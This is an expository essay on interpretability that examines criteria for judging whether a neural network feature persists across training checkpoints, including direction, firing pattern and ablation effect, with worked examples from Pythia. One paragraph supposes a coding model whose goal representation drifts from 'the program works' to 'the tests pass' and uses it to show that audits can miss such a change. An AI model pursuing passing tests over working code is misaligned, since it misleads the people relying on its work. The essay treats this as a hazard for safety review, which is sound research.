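# When a neural network feature at two training checkpoints is the same concept

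## What it means for a feature to persist through training

A neural network learns through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers save copies of the weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete network that they can run and analyze. Interpretability researchers look inside these networks for features, which are properties of the internal representation that may represent concepts, such as plural nouns or text in French. A feature persists through training if it is found at one checkpoint and is still there at another. This matters because developers often continue training a network after someone has studied it, and the earlier findings are of little use unless researchers can tell what happened to the features.

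Pythia-160M is a small language model with 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 of training to step 143,000. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes plural-noun features in this model, one of them specialized for plural subjects. In an invented example, a researcher examines the checkpoint at step 10,000 and finds a component that is active on plural nouns. In "The teachers near the desks", it is active on both "teachers" and "desks", and removing it makes the network less likely to continue with "are". At step 143,000, the researcher finds a candidate for the same feature that is active on "teachers" but not on "desks", apparently because it responds only to plural nouns that are the subject of a sentence. It points in a rather different direction in the network's internal space, and removing it has about half the effect. The researcher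 has to decide whether the old feature has become more precise or a different one now performs part of its function.

### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it has one vector for each token, a list of several hundred numbers in a model this small. These vectors are the network's activations. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received, so the vector at any depth is a sum of contributions from everything before it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this additive structure as central because it lets researchers split a computation into parts.

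Single neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector that the network can add to its activations in larger or smaller amounts. For example, in a toy network with two numbers per token, applying the direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 adds (3, 4) to the activations.

*‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, a post from Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, lists three uses of the word "feature": an attribute of the input, the pattern of activity by which a network represents that attribute, and an element of the tool that a researcher uses to look for such patterns. The team prefers "latent" for the third. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, make much the same distinction and reserve "feature"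 for the concept that a latent may represent. A latent is therefore a researcher's estimate of a feature in the network. If the plural-noun latent at step 143,000 differs from the one at step 10,000, either the network or the estimate has changed.

### One dictionary per checkpoint, or one for all

Most latents come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned stock, its dictionary. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, write the sum as

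â(x) = h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + hₘ(x)dₘ + b

where x is the input, a(x) is the network's activation vector on that input, and â(x) is the SAE's reconstruction of a(x). The number of latents is m, usually much larger than the number of entries in a(x). The vector dⱼ is the direction of latent j, scaled to length one. The number hⱼ(x), which is never negative, is how strongly latent j is active on x, and b is a constant vector.

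A latent therefore consists of a direction to add and a rule for when to add it. In the simplest design the rule is hⱼ(x) = max(0, wⱼ·a(x) + βⱼ). Here wⱼ is a second learned vector, called the encoder vector, and βⱼ is a learned constant. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Training makes the squared distance between a(x) and â(x) small, while a penalty on the sum of the activities hⱼ(x) keeps most of them at zero. Instead of using a penalty, some designs keep only a fixed number of the largest activities, such as 32. If the toy network's activation is (3.2, 4.0), b is zero, and the only active latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, the reconstruction is (3.0, 4.0) and the squared error is 0.04.

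An SAE fits the activations of one checkpoint. A second SAE, trained on a later checkpoint, has a dictionary of its own, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives this as the reason why separate SAEs cannot by themselves show which concepts two checkpoints share. The crosscoder is a way around this. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for comparing layers and models, and Ge and colleagues adapted it to checkpoints. It fits one dictionary to all of them at once:

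f(x) = σ( Σₜ Eᵗaᵗ(x) + c )

âᵗ(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x)dⱼᵗ + bᵗ

The superscript t marks a checkpoint and is not an exponent. On the first line, aᵗ(x) is the activation vector of checkpoint t, Eᵗ is a learned matrix that converts it into evidence for each latent, Σₜ adds the evidence over all checkpoints, c is a constant vector, and σ is a function that leaves most entries at zero. In the result f(x), the entry fⱼ(x) is how active latent j is. On the second line, âᵗ(x) is the reconstruction of aᵗ(x), dⱼᵗ is the direction of latent j at checkpoint t, Σⱼ adds over latents, and bᵗ is a constant vector.

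The activity fⱼ(x) has no superscript because a latent has one firing pattern for the whole of training, though it has a separate direction at each checkpoint. The lengths of these directions can vary, and the training penalty pushes them toward zero at checkpoints where the latent isn't useful, so Ge and colleagues use the length to measure the feature's strength. Suppose a latent has the direction vector (0.06, 0.08) at step 1,000 and (0.8, 0.6) at step 143,000. When its activity is 5, it contributes (0.3, 0.4) to the early network and (4, 3) to the late one. The feature has become ten times as strong and turned by about 16 degrees, but it has kept its index in the dictionary. Only the shape of the curve of length over training is informative, because multiplying all of a latent's lengths by the same factor, and adjusting its activity to match, doesn't change the fit, as *Learning to Read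 Out* (2026) points out for a similar design.

A researcher who follows one crosscoder latent through training assumes that a feature is the same if it is active on the same data points. Lindsey and colleagues contrast their crosscoder method with an older one that fits a single set of directions to every layer, where a feature is the same if it keeps its direction. Crosscoder latents are also estimates, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes as "an approximation" of what the network has learned.

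### Cosine, correlation, ablation and matching

With separate SAEs, the researcher has to compare latents afterwards. The most common measure is the cosine similarity of their directions, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses a common threshold for calling two latents a match, a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. This threshold is stricter in a space of several hundred dimensions than in two, because two random directions there are almost always close to right angles, and even a cosine of 0.3 would be unlikely by chance.

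A second method compares the latents' activity instead of their directions. The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same text, records each latent's activity on every token, and correlates the two lists. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use the ordinary Pearson formula. They subtract each latent's mean activity, multiply the resulting lists token by token, add up the products, and divide by the product of those lists' lengths as vectors. Suppose that on the four tokens "teachers", "near", "the", "desks", the early latent has activities (4, 0, 0, 4) and the late one has (2, 0, 0, 0). The correlation is 0.58. If the late latent's activities were (2, 0, 0, 2), the correlation would be exactly 1, because multiplying all of a latent's activities by the same positive number doesn't change the result. Suvorikova and colleagues don't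 subtract the means, and their version gives 0.71 for the first pair of lists, so readers need to know which formula was used to interpret a reported similarity.

Ablation tests what a latent does by removing its contribution and measuring how the network's output changes. The researcher runs the network up to the latent's layer, subtracts hⱼ(x)dⱼ from the activations, runs the remaining layers on the result, and compares the output with the normal one. In the toy network, ablating the latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 turns the activation (3.2, 4.0) into (0.2, 0). Suppose ablating the early plural latent lowers the network's score for "are" by 2 and raises its score for "is" by 1, while ablating the late latent lowers "are" by 1 and raises "is" by 0.5. The two changes have a cosine of 1 because the second is half the first.

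*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) applies a stricter test to SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. Li divides the squared distance between the two changes by the squared size of the first. For the plural latents this gives 1.25 / 5 = 0.25, the largest error that Li accepts. Comparing checkpoints is harder because each latent has to be ablated in its own network, so a difference in effect may come from the later layers and not from the latent.

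All these comparisons presuppose a pair of latents to compare. Latents have no natural order, as Paulo and Belrose explain: one can shuffle an SAE's latents without changing what it computes, so latent 512 in one dictionary has no special relation to latent 512 in another. The simplest remedy is to give each latent its nearest neighbor, but then several latents may claim the same partner. Let early latents A and B have these similarities to late latents X and Y:

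| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

X is the nearest neighbor of both A and B. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total similarity. Matching A with X and B with Y would total 1.0, while matching A with Y and B with X totals 1.6, so the algorithm matches A with Y even though A is more similar to X. A latent's match therefore depends on which other latents are in the set. The algorithm also assigns partners to latents that have no real counterpart, so researchers discard weak pairs. Stecher and colleagues require a correlation of at least 0.5. Paulo and Belrose run one matching on directions and another on encoder vectors, and accept a pair only if it appears in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

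### Four criteria

These measurements do not settle which kind of likeness makes a later feature the same feature. Four answers are in competition:

- A feature is the same if it keeps its direction in activation space.
- A feature is the same if the same inputs activate it.
- A feature is the same if removing or altering it changes the network's output in the same way.
- A feature is the same if it does the same job in producing the network's behavior across situations, whichever units carry it.

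If the plural latents have a cosine of 0.3, they fall below the usual threshold for sharing a direction. Their firing patterns have a correlation of 0.58, which passes one published cut-off, and the effects of ablating them are at the boundary of Li's test. Both latents help the verb agree with its subject, but finding out whether they do so in the same situations would require testing many more sentences.

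### Similarity, descent and meaning

Part of the difficulty is that "is it the same feature?" can mean three different things. One is whether two latents are similar. Similarity comes in degrees, and a researcher can measure it from the two checkpoints alone.

To trace whether one latent developed from the other, Stecher and colleagues match each checkpoint to the next and define a lineage as an unbroken chain of matches. The first and last latents in a chain need not be alike. If a direction keeps a cosine of 0.9 with its predecessor at every step and always turns the same way in one plane, its cosine with the original falls to 0.22 after three steps. Conversely, two features can be alike without one developing from the other, since a network might lose its plural-noun feature and later learn a new one that closely resembles it. A chain of matches is indirect evidence of descent because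 it still consists of similarities, only between closer checkpoints. A more direct test would suppress the early feature during training and see whether the later one still forms.

Two features with similar directions may still represent different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) draws on philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, what that state represents. The words "dog" and "Hund" are different vehicles with the same content. If a direction stayed the same during training while the network came to use it for something else, it would be one vehicle with two contents in succession. Similarity between directions is similarity between vehicles, so it takes a further argument to show that the content is also the same.

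Researchers disagree about what that argument should rest on. Williams and colleagues suggest that a state's content might be fixed by its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes up an account by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben that requires more than one of these relations. On his account, the part of the model must be active when the concept is present in the input, and manipulating that part must change the role the concept plays in the prediction.

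The plural latents show why two highly similar latents may still represent different concepts. One seems to represent plural nouns and the other plural subjects. If every plural noun in a text sample happened to be a subject, their firing patterns could correlate perfectly despite this difference.

### What has to stay fixed for a given use

Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the best division depends on whether a researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalization or detect deception. Whether features at two checkpoints count as the same also seems to depend on the researcher's aim. Barez and colleagues note that different properties may matter for safety auditing than for understanding behavior, and that existing evaluations of SAEs often do not distinguish between such aims.

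Someone who wants to reuse a probe on a later checkpoint needs the feature's direction to stay fixed, or nearly so. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with a fixed vector. If that vector is (0.6, 0.8), a feature at strength 5 in the same direction adds 5 to the score. If the feature turns to (0.8, 0.6), it adds 4.8, and the probe probably still works. If it turns to (−0.8, 0.6), it adds nothing, so the probe no longer detects the concept, although the network may represent it as well as before. Whether the network uses the feature doesn't matter for this purpose.

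An explanation of a computation, such as how the network arrives at "are", depends on what activates the feature and on what the feature then causes. If the feature's direction changes and the later layers change with it, so that they respond to the new direction exactly as they did to the old one, the explanation still holds. It no longer holds if the later layers stop responding to the feature, even if the feature's direction stays the same.

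A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the network's choices toward it. That outcome in the world is its objective. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hope of reviewing AI models as programmers review software, by examining only what has changed since the last approved version. To carry over the approval of a goal, a reviewer would have to know that the goal representation still has the same objective. Suppose a coding system has an internal state that stands for "the program works", and further training turns it into one that stands for "the tests pass". The two objectives agree wherever the tests are sound. In a sample of such cases, the direction, the firing pattern and the effect of ablation could all be unchanged. The approval would still be invalid, because the objectives differ where the tests are faulty, and the sample includes no such cases.

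## The view that a feature is its direction

The best reason to identify a feature with its direction is that later layers read activations much as a probe does. Each neuron takes the dot product of the activation vector with its own weight vector. As long as the feature's direction and the weights that read it stay the same, every later component gets the same signal from the feature.

Researchers' tools, such as probes, also depend on directions. A steering vector, which a researcher adds to the activations to change the network's behavior, keeps working only if the network still uses that direction in the same way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes five small networks trained to match brackets, with identical input and output weights but separately learned inner weights. A steering vector that shifted one network's count of open brackets worked about as well in the others,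 because the shared output weights read the count from a fixed direction. A vector for a signal used mainly by the inner layers had quite different effects in the other networks.

The test also takes little computation, because a researcher who has two dictionaries can compare two latents with one cosine and no text. Comparing firing patterns or ablation effects requires running both networks on a sample of text, and the result depends on what the sample contains. A latent that is active once in a million tokens is as easy to compare by direction as one that is active in every sentence.

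### SAE-Track

To follow a direction through training, a researcher has to know which latent in the next dictionary to compare it with. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, avoid this matching step with a method called SAE-Track. They train an SAE from a random start on the first checkpoint. For each later checkpoint, they copy the previous SAE and continue training the copy on the new checkpoint's activations. Every latent keeps its index, so its successive directions form a trajectory. On Pythia-410M, the first SAE took 300 million tokens to train, and most of the later ones took 15 million each.

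The method relies on activations changing little from one SAE to the next. Xu and colleagues prove this for a single training step. The step changes the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient. If the gradient's length is at most G, and a change in the weights changes an activation vector by at most L times as much, then

‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖ ≤ ηLG

where x(t) is the activation vector on a fixed input after step t. But Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and in this run Xu and colleagues used only every fifth one. Over 5,000 steps, the same argument allows a change 5,000 times as large. They acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make features harder to track.

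Starting from the previous SAE also favors stability, because a latent moves only if training pushes it, and that push can be weak. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an ordinary SAE that explained 82% of the variance in the activations after a tenth of its training, although its directions still had cosine similarities of about 0.8 with their random starting values. SAEs whose directions had to stay that close to a random start performed competitively with ordinary ones on several measures. A latent in SAE-Track could therefore resemble its predecessor because the SAE reconstructs the activations well enough without moving it.

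The method also traces every late latent back to an earlier one, so a feature that the network forms late in training has to take over the index of an older latent. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that this makes SAE-Track ill-suited to detecting new features. Xu and colleagues give an example of a latent that changed while keeping its index. At the first checkpoint, it was active on the word "firm" in phrases such as "hold firm" and "oil firm". At the last checkpoint, its strongest activations were all on the business sense. Other latents moved to a different word or concept. An unbroken index shows that one SAE latent developed from another, but a latent is only an estimate of what is in the network.

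Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backward, from the last checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall pattern. This makes it unlikely that early features dominated the result by occupying the dictionary first. The backward run doesn't measure the effect of starting each SAE from a neighboring one, because it also starts them that way.

### Dictionaries that still fit after further training

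Better evidence for stable directions comes from applying an old dictionary, unchanged, to a later network. Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations and human preferences. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, then applied them to the chat versions. They measured the unexplained variance, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always guessing the mean.

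The loss was 7 to 8% relative to the SAEs' performance on the base models, and about 9% relative to new SAEs trained on the chat models. Switching the base model's input from general text to conversations caused a loss of about 5%, and switching to the fine-tuned chat model added only 2 to 3%. By contrast, when McCann applied an SAE from one Pythia-70M network to others with different random starts, it did worse than guessing the mean in most layers.

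Even so, a dictionary can fit well as a whole without each feature keeping its direction. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for linear autoencoders, which don't limit how many latents are active. Rotating the directions together within the space they span leaves every reconstruction unchanged. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the activation (3, 4) with strengths 3 and 4, and the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) reconstruct it equally well with strengths 5 and 0. An SAE's limit on active latents makes some of these choices better than others, but a test from McCann suggests that reconstruction is still a loose criterion. In the bracket-matching networks, SAEs explained 94 to 98% of the variance in random vectors that shared only the mean and covariance of real activations. Galichin and colleagues' result therefore shows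 that the chat model's activations occupy much the same region as the base model's, but not that individual features kept their directions.

Du and colleagues extend the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They train a single SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all its later checkpoints, then apply it unchanged to each. Their main experiment covers 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to solve math problems. They compare the set of active latents at each checkpoint with the base model's set, dividing the number of latents in both by the number in either. This overlap falls steadily from 1.0, where the base model is compared with itself, to 0.716 after 600 steps. Two sets of 32 latents with that overlap would share 26 or 27.

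Most of the change was in about ten latents. When Du and colleagues added the directions of those that had become stronger to the base model's activations, its share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. These directions evidently already had much of their later effect before reinforcement learning began, so steering vectors from one checkpoint could also work at the other.

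The method holds directions fixed, so the falling overlap is not evidence about them. If a feature turned from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the pooled dictionary contained both directions, the researcher would see one latent fade and another grow. The dictionary also leaves 52 to 54% of the variance unexplained at every checkpoint, and features could turn within that part unnoticed. Galichin and colleagues' test is harder to pass because their SAEs had never been trained on the chat models.

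### Directions that turn

Fine-tuning and short reinforcement learning runs change a network much less than its original training does. Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 32 checkpoints spanning Pythia's whole training run. In Pythia-160M, most latents' directions before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to their directions afterward. The directions then turned more slowly, and the final ones still had notable cosine similarity with those from just after step 1,000.

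The slower rotation after step 1,000 is better evidence against the direction criterion than the break at that step, because the features existed by then. The latents in this analysis mostly begin to form around step 1,000, so their direction vectors are very short before it. Small errors in the crosscoder can make a very short vector point almost anywhere, so it would probably be nearly orthogonal to the later direction by chance. The break may therefore mean that the features did not exist yet rather than that they rotated.

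These features also last a long time. Ge and colleagues count a latent as present at a checkpoint if the length of its direction vector exceeds 0.3, and most of the latents that form during training are present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. The maximum for a latent that forms at step 1,000 is 66%, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step. If each latent is one feature, which depends on the crosscoder's assumption of a shared firing pattern, then features routinely persist through changes of direction. Someone defending the direction criterion would have to say that the crosscoder has combined several features under one index.

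Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with SAE-Track, which doesn't assume a shared firing pattern. Most directions in Pythia-410M changed considerably, and many kept changing after the latent had acquired a stable meaning. Xu and colleagues judged a latent's meaning from the 25 inputs that activated it most. Because SAE-Track is biased toward stability, this drift is more convincing than a finding of stability would have been. Some of the drift may still come from continued SAE training rather than from the network.

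Reinforcement learning can also change a feature's direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared a small base model with a published version that had undergone reinforcement learning on math problems. In each model, Nabi fitted a probe to distinguish math problems from factual questions. Both probes separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but the cosine between their directions averaged only 0.45 across the layers.

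Part of this difference comes from uncertainty in estimating the direction. Two ways of estimating it in the base model alone gave directions with an average cosine of 0.85, so 0.85 is a better baseline than 1, but 0.45 is still well below it. Nabi did not run the reinforcement learning, so other differences between the published model and the base model may also contribute. The near-perfect score comes from a probe refitted to the new model, so it does not show that the old probe would fail. With a cosine of 0.45, a feature at strength 5 would still add 2.25 to the old probe's score. Whether that is enough depends on how much other features add to the score.

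### The same direction on different inputs

Galichin and colleagues raise a different problem for the criterion. They looked at the tokens on which the base and chat models' activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were roughly 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The base SAE captured much of the change: its reconstruction of the chat model's activation was closer to that activation than the base model's own activation was. But it used different latents for the two models, and the overlap between the active sets (intersection over union) was only 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active on each token, the two sets shared between about 18 and 67.

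Overlap on other tokens is probably higher, because Galichin and colleagues chose these for their differences. They conclude that fine-tuning creates few new features and mostly changes when existing ones are active, which they call feature drift. An intervention in one model supported this by showing that features that began responding to harmful requests after fine-tuning help produce the model's refusals.

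Calling this "drift" assumes the direction criterion. Suppose a direction is active on descriptions of accidents in the base model and on requests for dangerous help in the chat model. Someone who identifies features with directions will say that the model uses an old feature on new occasions. That may be right if the direction represents danger in general, but the chat model may instead have reused the direction for a new concept. Comparing the directions can't settle which is true, because they would be identical either way.

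### Comparing directions after a rotation

Defenders of the direction criterion have a good reply to the evidence that directions turn. The axes of activation space are to some extent a convention. If training rotated every activation vector, and also rotated every weight vector that reads them, all the dot products would stay the same:

(Rw) · (Ra) = w · a

Here a is an activation vector, w is a weight vector and R is the rotation. The network would compute the same thing even though every direction had changed. On this view, a researcher should find the rotation common to the whole space and undo it before comparing directions.

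The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses to align a model's activations in different languages and traces to work by Schönemann in 1966. The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same inputs. Matrix A has one row for each input, containing the early checkpoint's activation vector minus the average vector, and matrix B has the corresponding rows for the late checkpoint. The alignment is the matrix R that minimizes

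‖AR − B‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. The condition on R allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) justifies this restriction by showing that if two models give nearly the same dot products between items, some such R brings their representations close together.

Suppose that the early network has the activation (5, 0) on "teachers" and (0, 5) on "ran". Its plural feature has direction (1, 0) and its verb feature has direction (0, 1). For simplicity, this example doesn't subtract the averages. If the late activations are (3, 4) and (−4, 3), both features have turned by 53 degrees. Their cosines with their earlier directions are 0.6, below the usual threshold of 0.7. Once the alignment corrects for this rotation, both cosines are 1.

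Now suppose that only the plural feature turns, so that the late activations are (3, 4) and (0, 5). The two features were at right angles and are now 37 degrees apart, and no rotation can reproduce that. The best compromise is to rotate everything by about 27 degrees:

| Feature | Cosine before alignment | Cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Plural (turned by 53 degrees) | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Verb (did not turn) | 1.00 | 0.89 |

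After alignment, both features pass the threshold and seem to have changed equally. In a real network with hundreds of dimensions, one feature has much less influence on the overall rotation, so a feature that turned alone would usually stand out. But when many features turn in different ways, the researcher can't tell from the alignment which of them moved.

McCann tested the reply on steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia-70M network. An SAE's explained variance (1 minus the unexplained variance) was 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 on the other, which rose to 0.73 after a Procrustes alignment. A common rotation therefore accounts for much but not all of the change in this network. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls this test the most dubious part of the experiment because it covers only one layer of one network at two points in training.

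The size of the rotation shows that a raw cosine may carry little information. McCann reports that ‖R − I‖ is 16.81, where I is the identity matrix. In a space with d dimensions, ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2tr(R), where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries, and the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is tr(R)/d. With d = 512, the average cosine is 0.72. An average direction would just pass the usual threshold, yet the SAE as a whole failed completely.

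Raw cosines were even more misleading between networks with different random starts. The fitted rotations looked entirely random, but the best matches between the SAEs' directions had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. Directions that followed the networks' features probably would not match so well across a random rotation. The SAEs may have matched because they began from the same random values and stayed close to them, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

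The axes are also not purely a convention. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tested how well single axes of a model's activation space line up with a set of target features. In all three of its settings, the model's own axes lined up better than randomly rotated ones, though much worse than those of the best rotation. Ignoring a common rotation therefore discards a little information about the network.

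### What the alignment assumes

One of the criterion's main attractions is that it needs no data, but alignment requires activations paired by input. In the first example, the researcher pairs (5, 0) with (3, 4) because both are activations on "teachers". If the researcher instead pairs the early activation on "teachers" with the late activation on "ran", a reflection also fits perfectly, but it maps the old plural direction onto the new verb direction. The researcher therefore needs the shared inputs as well as the geometry to tell which late activation corresponds to which early one.

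This only partly adopts the view that a feature is defined by the inputs that activate it, because the procedure pairs whole activation vectors and doesn't require any single feature to have kept its firing pattern. A feature could start responding to new inputs and still keep its aligned direction if most other features kept responding to the same inputs. In McCann's comparison of networks with different random starts, the two criteria gave different results. After alignment, an SAE from one network explained 85 to 99% of the variance in another, but its latents' firing patterns in the two networks had average correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

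A researcher could try to avoid this dependence on inputs by using causal effects. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares different models instead of checkpoints, shows that a rotation between two models exists exactly when their responses to steering agree. In practice, the responses agree only approximately. This approach still relies on a criterion other than direction, because it justifies the rotation by what directions do to the output.

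With alignment, the criterion therefore still works when the whole space rotates, but it then depends on a feature's position relative to the other features. Reusing an old probe without modification still requires the raw direction to stay the same. Aligned directions can help show whether the network has kept the feature, on the assumption that enough of its other responses to the shared inputs have stayed the same.

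## The view that a feature is defined by the inputs that activate it

Undoing a rotation requires the activations of both checkpoints on the same inputs. A researcher could use the same activations to check whether the two features are active on the same inputs, without comparing their geometry. On this view, a feature is a detector, and it remains the same feature as long as it detects the same things.

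People usually decide what a detector stands for by looking at what activates it. A device that sounds when there is smoke and is otherwise silent is a smoke detector, whatever its wiring. Interpretability researchers do much the same. Ge and colleagues name a feature after the text on which it is most active, as does *Crosscoding Through Time*. If the label "plural nouns" summarizes the inputs that activate a feature, the feature keeps that label as long as those inputs stay the same.

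The test also gives the same result after any rotation of the activation space, or any other invertible linear change, because the encoder vectors can change to compensate. If an activation vector a becomes Ma, for an invertible matrix M, replacing the encoder vector w with (M⁻¹)ᵀw gives exactly the old activity. In the earlier example, the activations on "teachers" and "ran" went from (5, 0) and (0, 5) to (3, 4) and (0, 5), which no rotation could do. The encoder vectors (5/3, 0) and (−4/3, 1) still give the plural feature activities of 5 and 0 and the verb feature activities of 0 and 5. It is less certain that an SAE trained on the new activations would find these encoder vectors, because a change that distorts distances also changes which reconstructions have a small error.

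A latent's direction gives no information about when it is active. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes this point about cosine similarity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn a latent with the correct direction that is almost never active, because only a limited number of latents can be active at once and others are selected instead. Such a latent would pass a test that compares directions, even though it is rarely active. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

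### Firing patterns at seven checkpoints

Stecher and colleagues used this criterion to study how features change during training. They trained independent SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000, on four layers of each model. They ran every checkpoint on the same 20,000 tokens and linked latents into lineages by matching firing patterns from one checkpoint to the next, with the cut-off of 0.5. They didn't use directions in the matching, so they could check afterwards how much the directions had changed.

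They concentrate on lineages that are present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, which they call persistent carriers. Pythia-160M has 51 of these, among 2,408 active latents at the end of training, and Pythia-410M has 49 among 4,114. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 already existed. Their firing patterns by then correlated highly with their final ones, while their directions were little closer to the final directions than chance. The directions approached their final values gradually over the rest of training. At step 1,000 Pythia-160M was still a poor predictor of text, with a loss above 5 nats compared with about 2.9 at the end. (A nat is the unit of the loss. These figures correspond to typical probabilities for the correct next token of less than 0.7% and about 5.5%.)

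If that is right, what a feature detects stabilizes well before its direction does, and a researcher who tracked features by direction would miss most of the continuity. But part of the pattern follows from how Stecher and colleagues chose the carriers. They kept latents whose firing patterns stayed similar from one checkpoint to the next, and they set no such condition on directions. They also required a lineage to be present in at least four of the six checkpoints, so it had to begin by step 40,000. They report that when they required presence in all six, every remaining carrier existed by step 1,000, but that rule excludes any lineage that began later. A fairer comparison would also select latents with stable directions and measure when their firing patterns stabilized. The selection doesn't explain the whole pattern, because firing patterns that are moderately correlated from one checkpoint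 to the next can still drift until the last no longer resembles the first.

The early directions could also look random because the SAEs estimated them badly. Each SAE trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, so it received at most 256,000 activation vectors, compared with 300 million tokens for the first SAE in SAE-Track. Poor estimates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the later SAEs trained on just as little data and their directions agreed much better.

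One layer shows how much the criterion depends on the SAE. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, and nearly all of the remaining latents were active on every token. By this criterion, almost every feature in the layer had disappeared, yet the model's loss kept falling. By the end of training, the layer's activations had collapsed into roughly 13 dimensions, and the SAE reconstructed them so poorly that the model predicted better when Stecher and colleagues replaced the activations with their average than when they used the SAE's reconstruction. Ten times as much SAE training produced 38 active latents instead of 37. The layer clearly reorganized, but these firing patterns don't show how many of its features persisted.

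### Old directions and new readers

Stecher and colleagues also tested what would happen if the carriers had kept their early directions. They ran the final model with SAE reconstructions in place of its activations at all four layers, so that changing a latent would affect the input to later layers. In one run they gave every carrier its direction from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. In a second they restored the early encoder vectors instead, and in a third they removed the carriers. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, over the same model with unaltered reconstructions.

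| Change to the carriers | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| Directions from step 1,000 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Encoder vectors from step 1,000 | +0.58 | +0.44 |

An increase of 0.96 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about 38% of what it was. Restoring the old directions was therefore at least as harmful as removing the carriers.

This is probably because the later layers read the new directions. If the old direction is at right angles to the new one, a neuron that reads the new direction gets no input from a vector along the old one, just as if the feature had been removed. That vector also adds to the input of any neuron that reads along the old direction, which could make using the old direction worse than removing the feature. In Pythia-410M, the harm from using the old directions was above the 95% confidence interval for removal,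 0.48 to 0.56. In Pythia-160M, that interval runs from 0.51 to 1.26, so the small difference there is weak evidence.

The test combines directions from step 1,000 with the later layers' new weights, and those directions may have suited the weights the layers had at the time. A defender of the direction criterion might still argue that a feature which works in only one direction is tied to that direction, but the test doesn't establish that the feature works in only one. It shows that a direction is useful only to components that read it, so a change in direction is little evidence about whether the feature survived. The test also doesn't show that the old directions ever worked, because random ones would probably have reduced performance about as much.

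*Learning to Read Out* does the reverse, applying a later checkpoint's weights to an earlier activation. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B's last-layer activation at step 1,000 favors "is" when decoded with that checkpoint's own output weights, but favors the correct verb, "are", when decoded with the final checkpoint's output weights. Later weights can therefore sometimes use earlier representations, and in this example they do so better than the weights from the same checkpoint as the activation.

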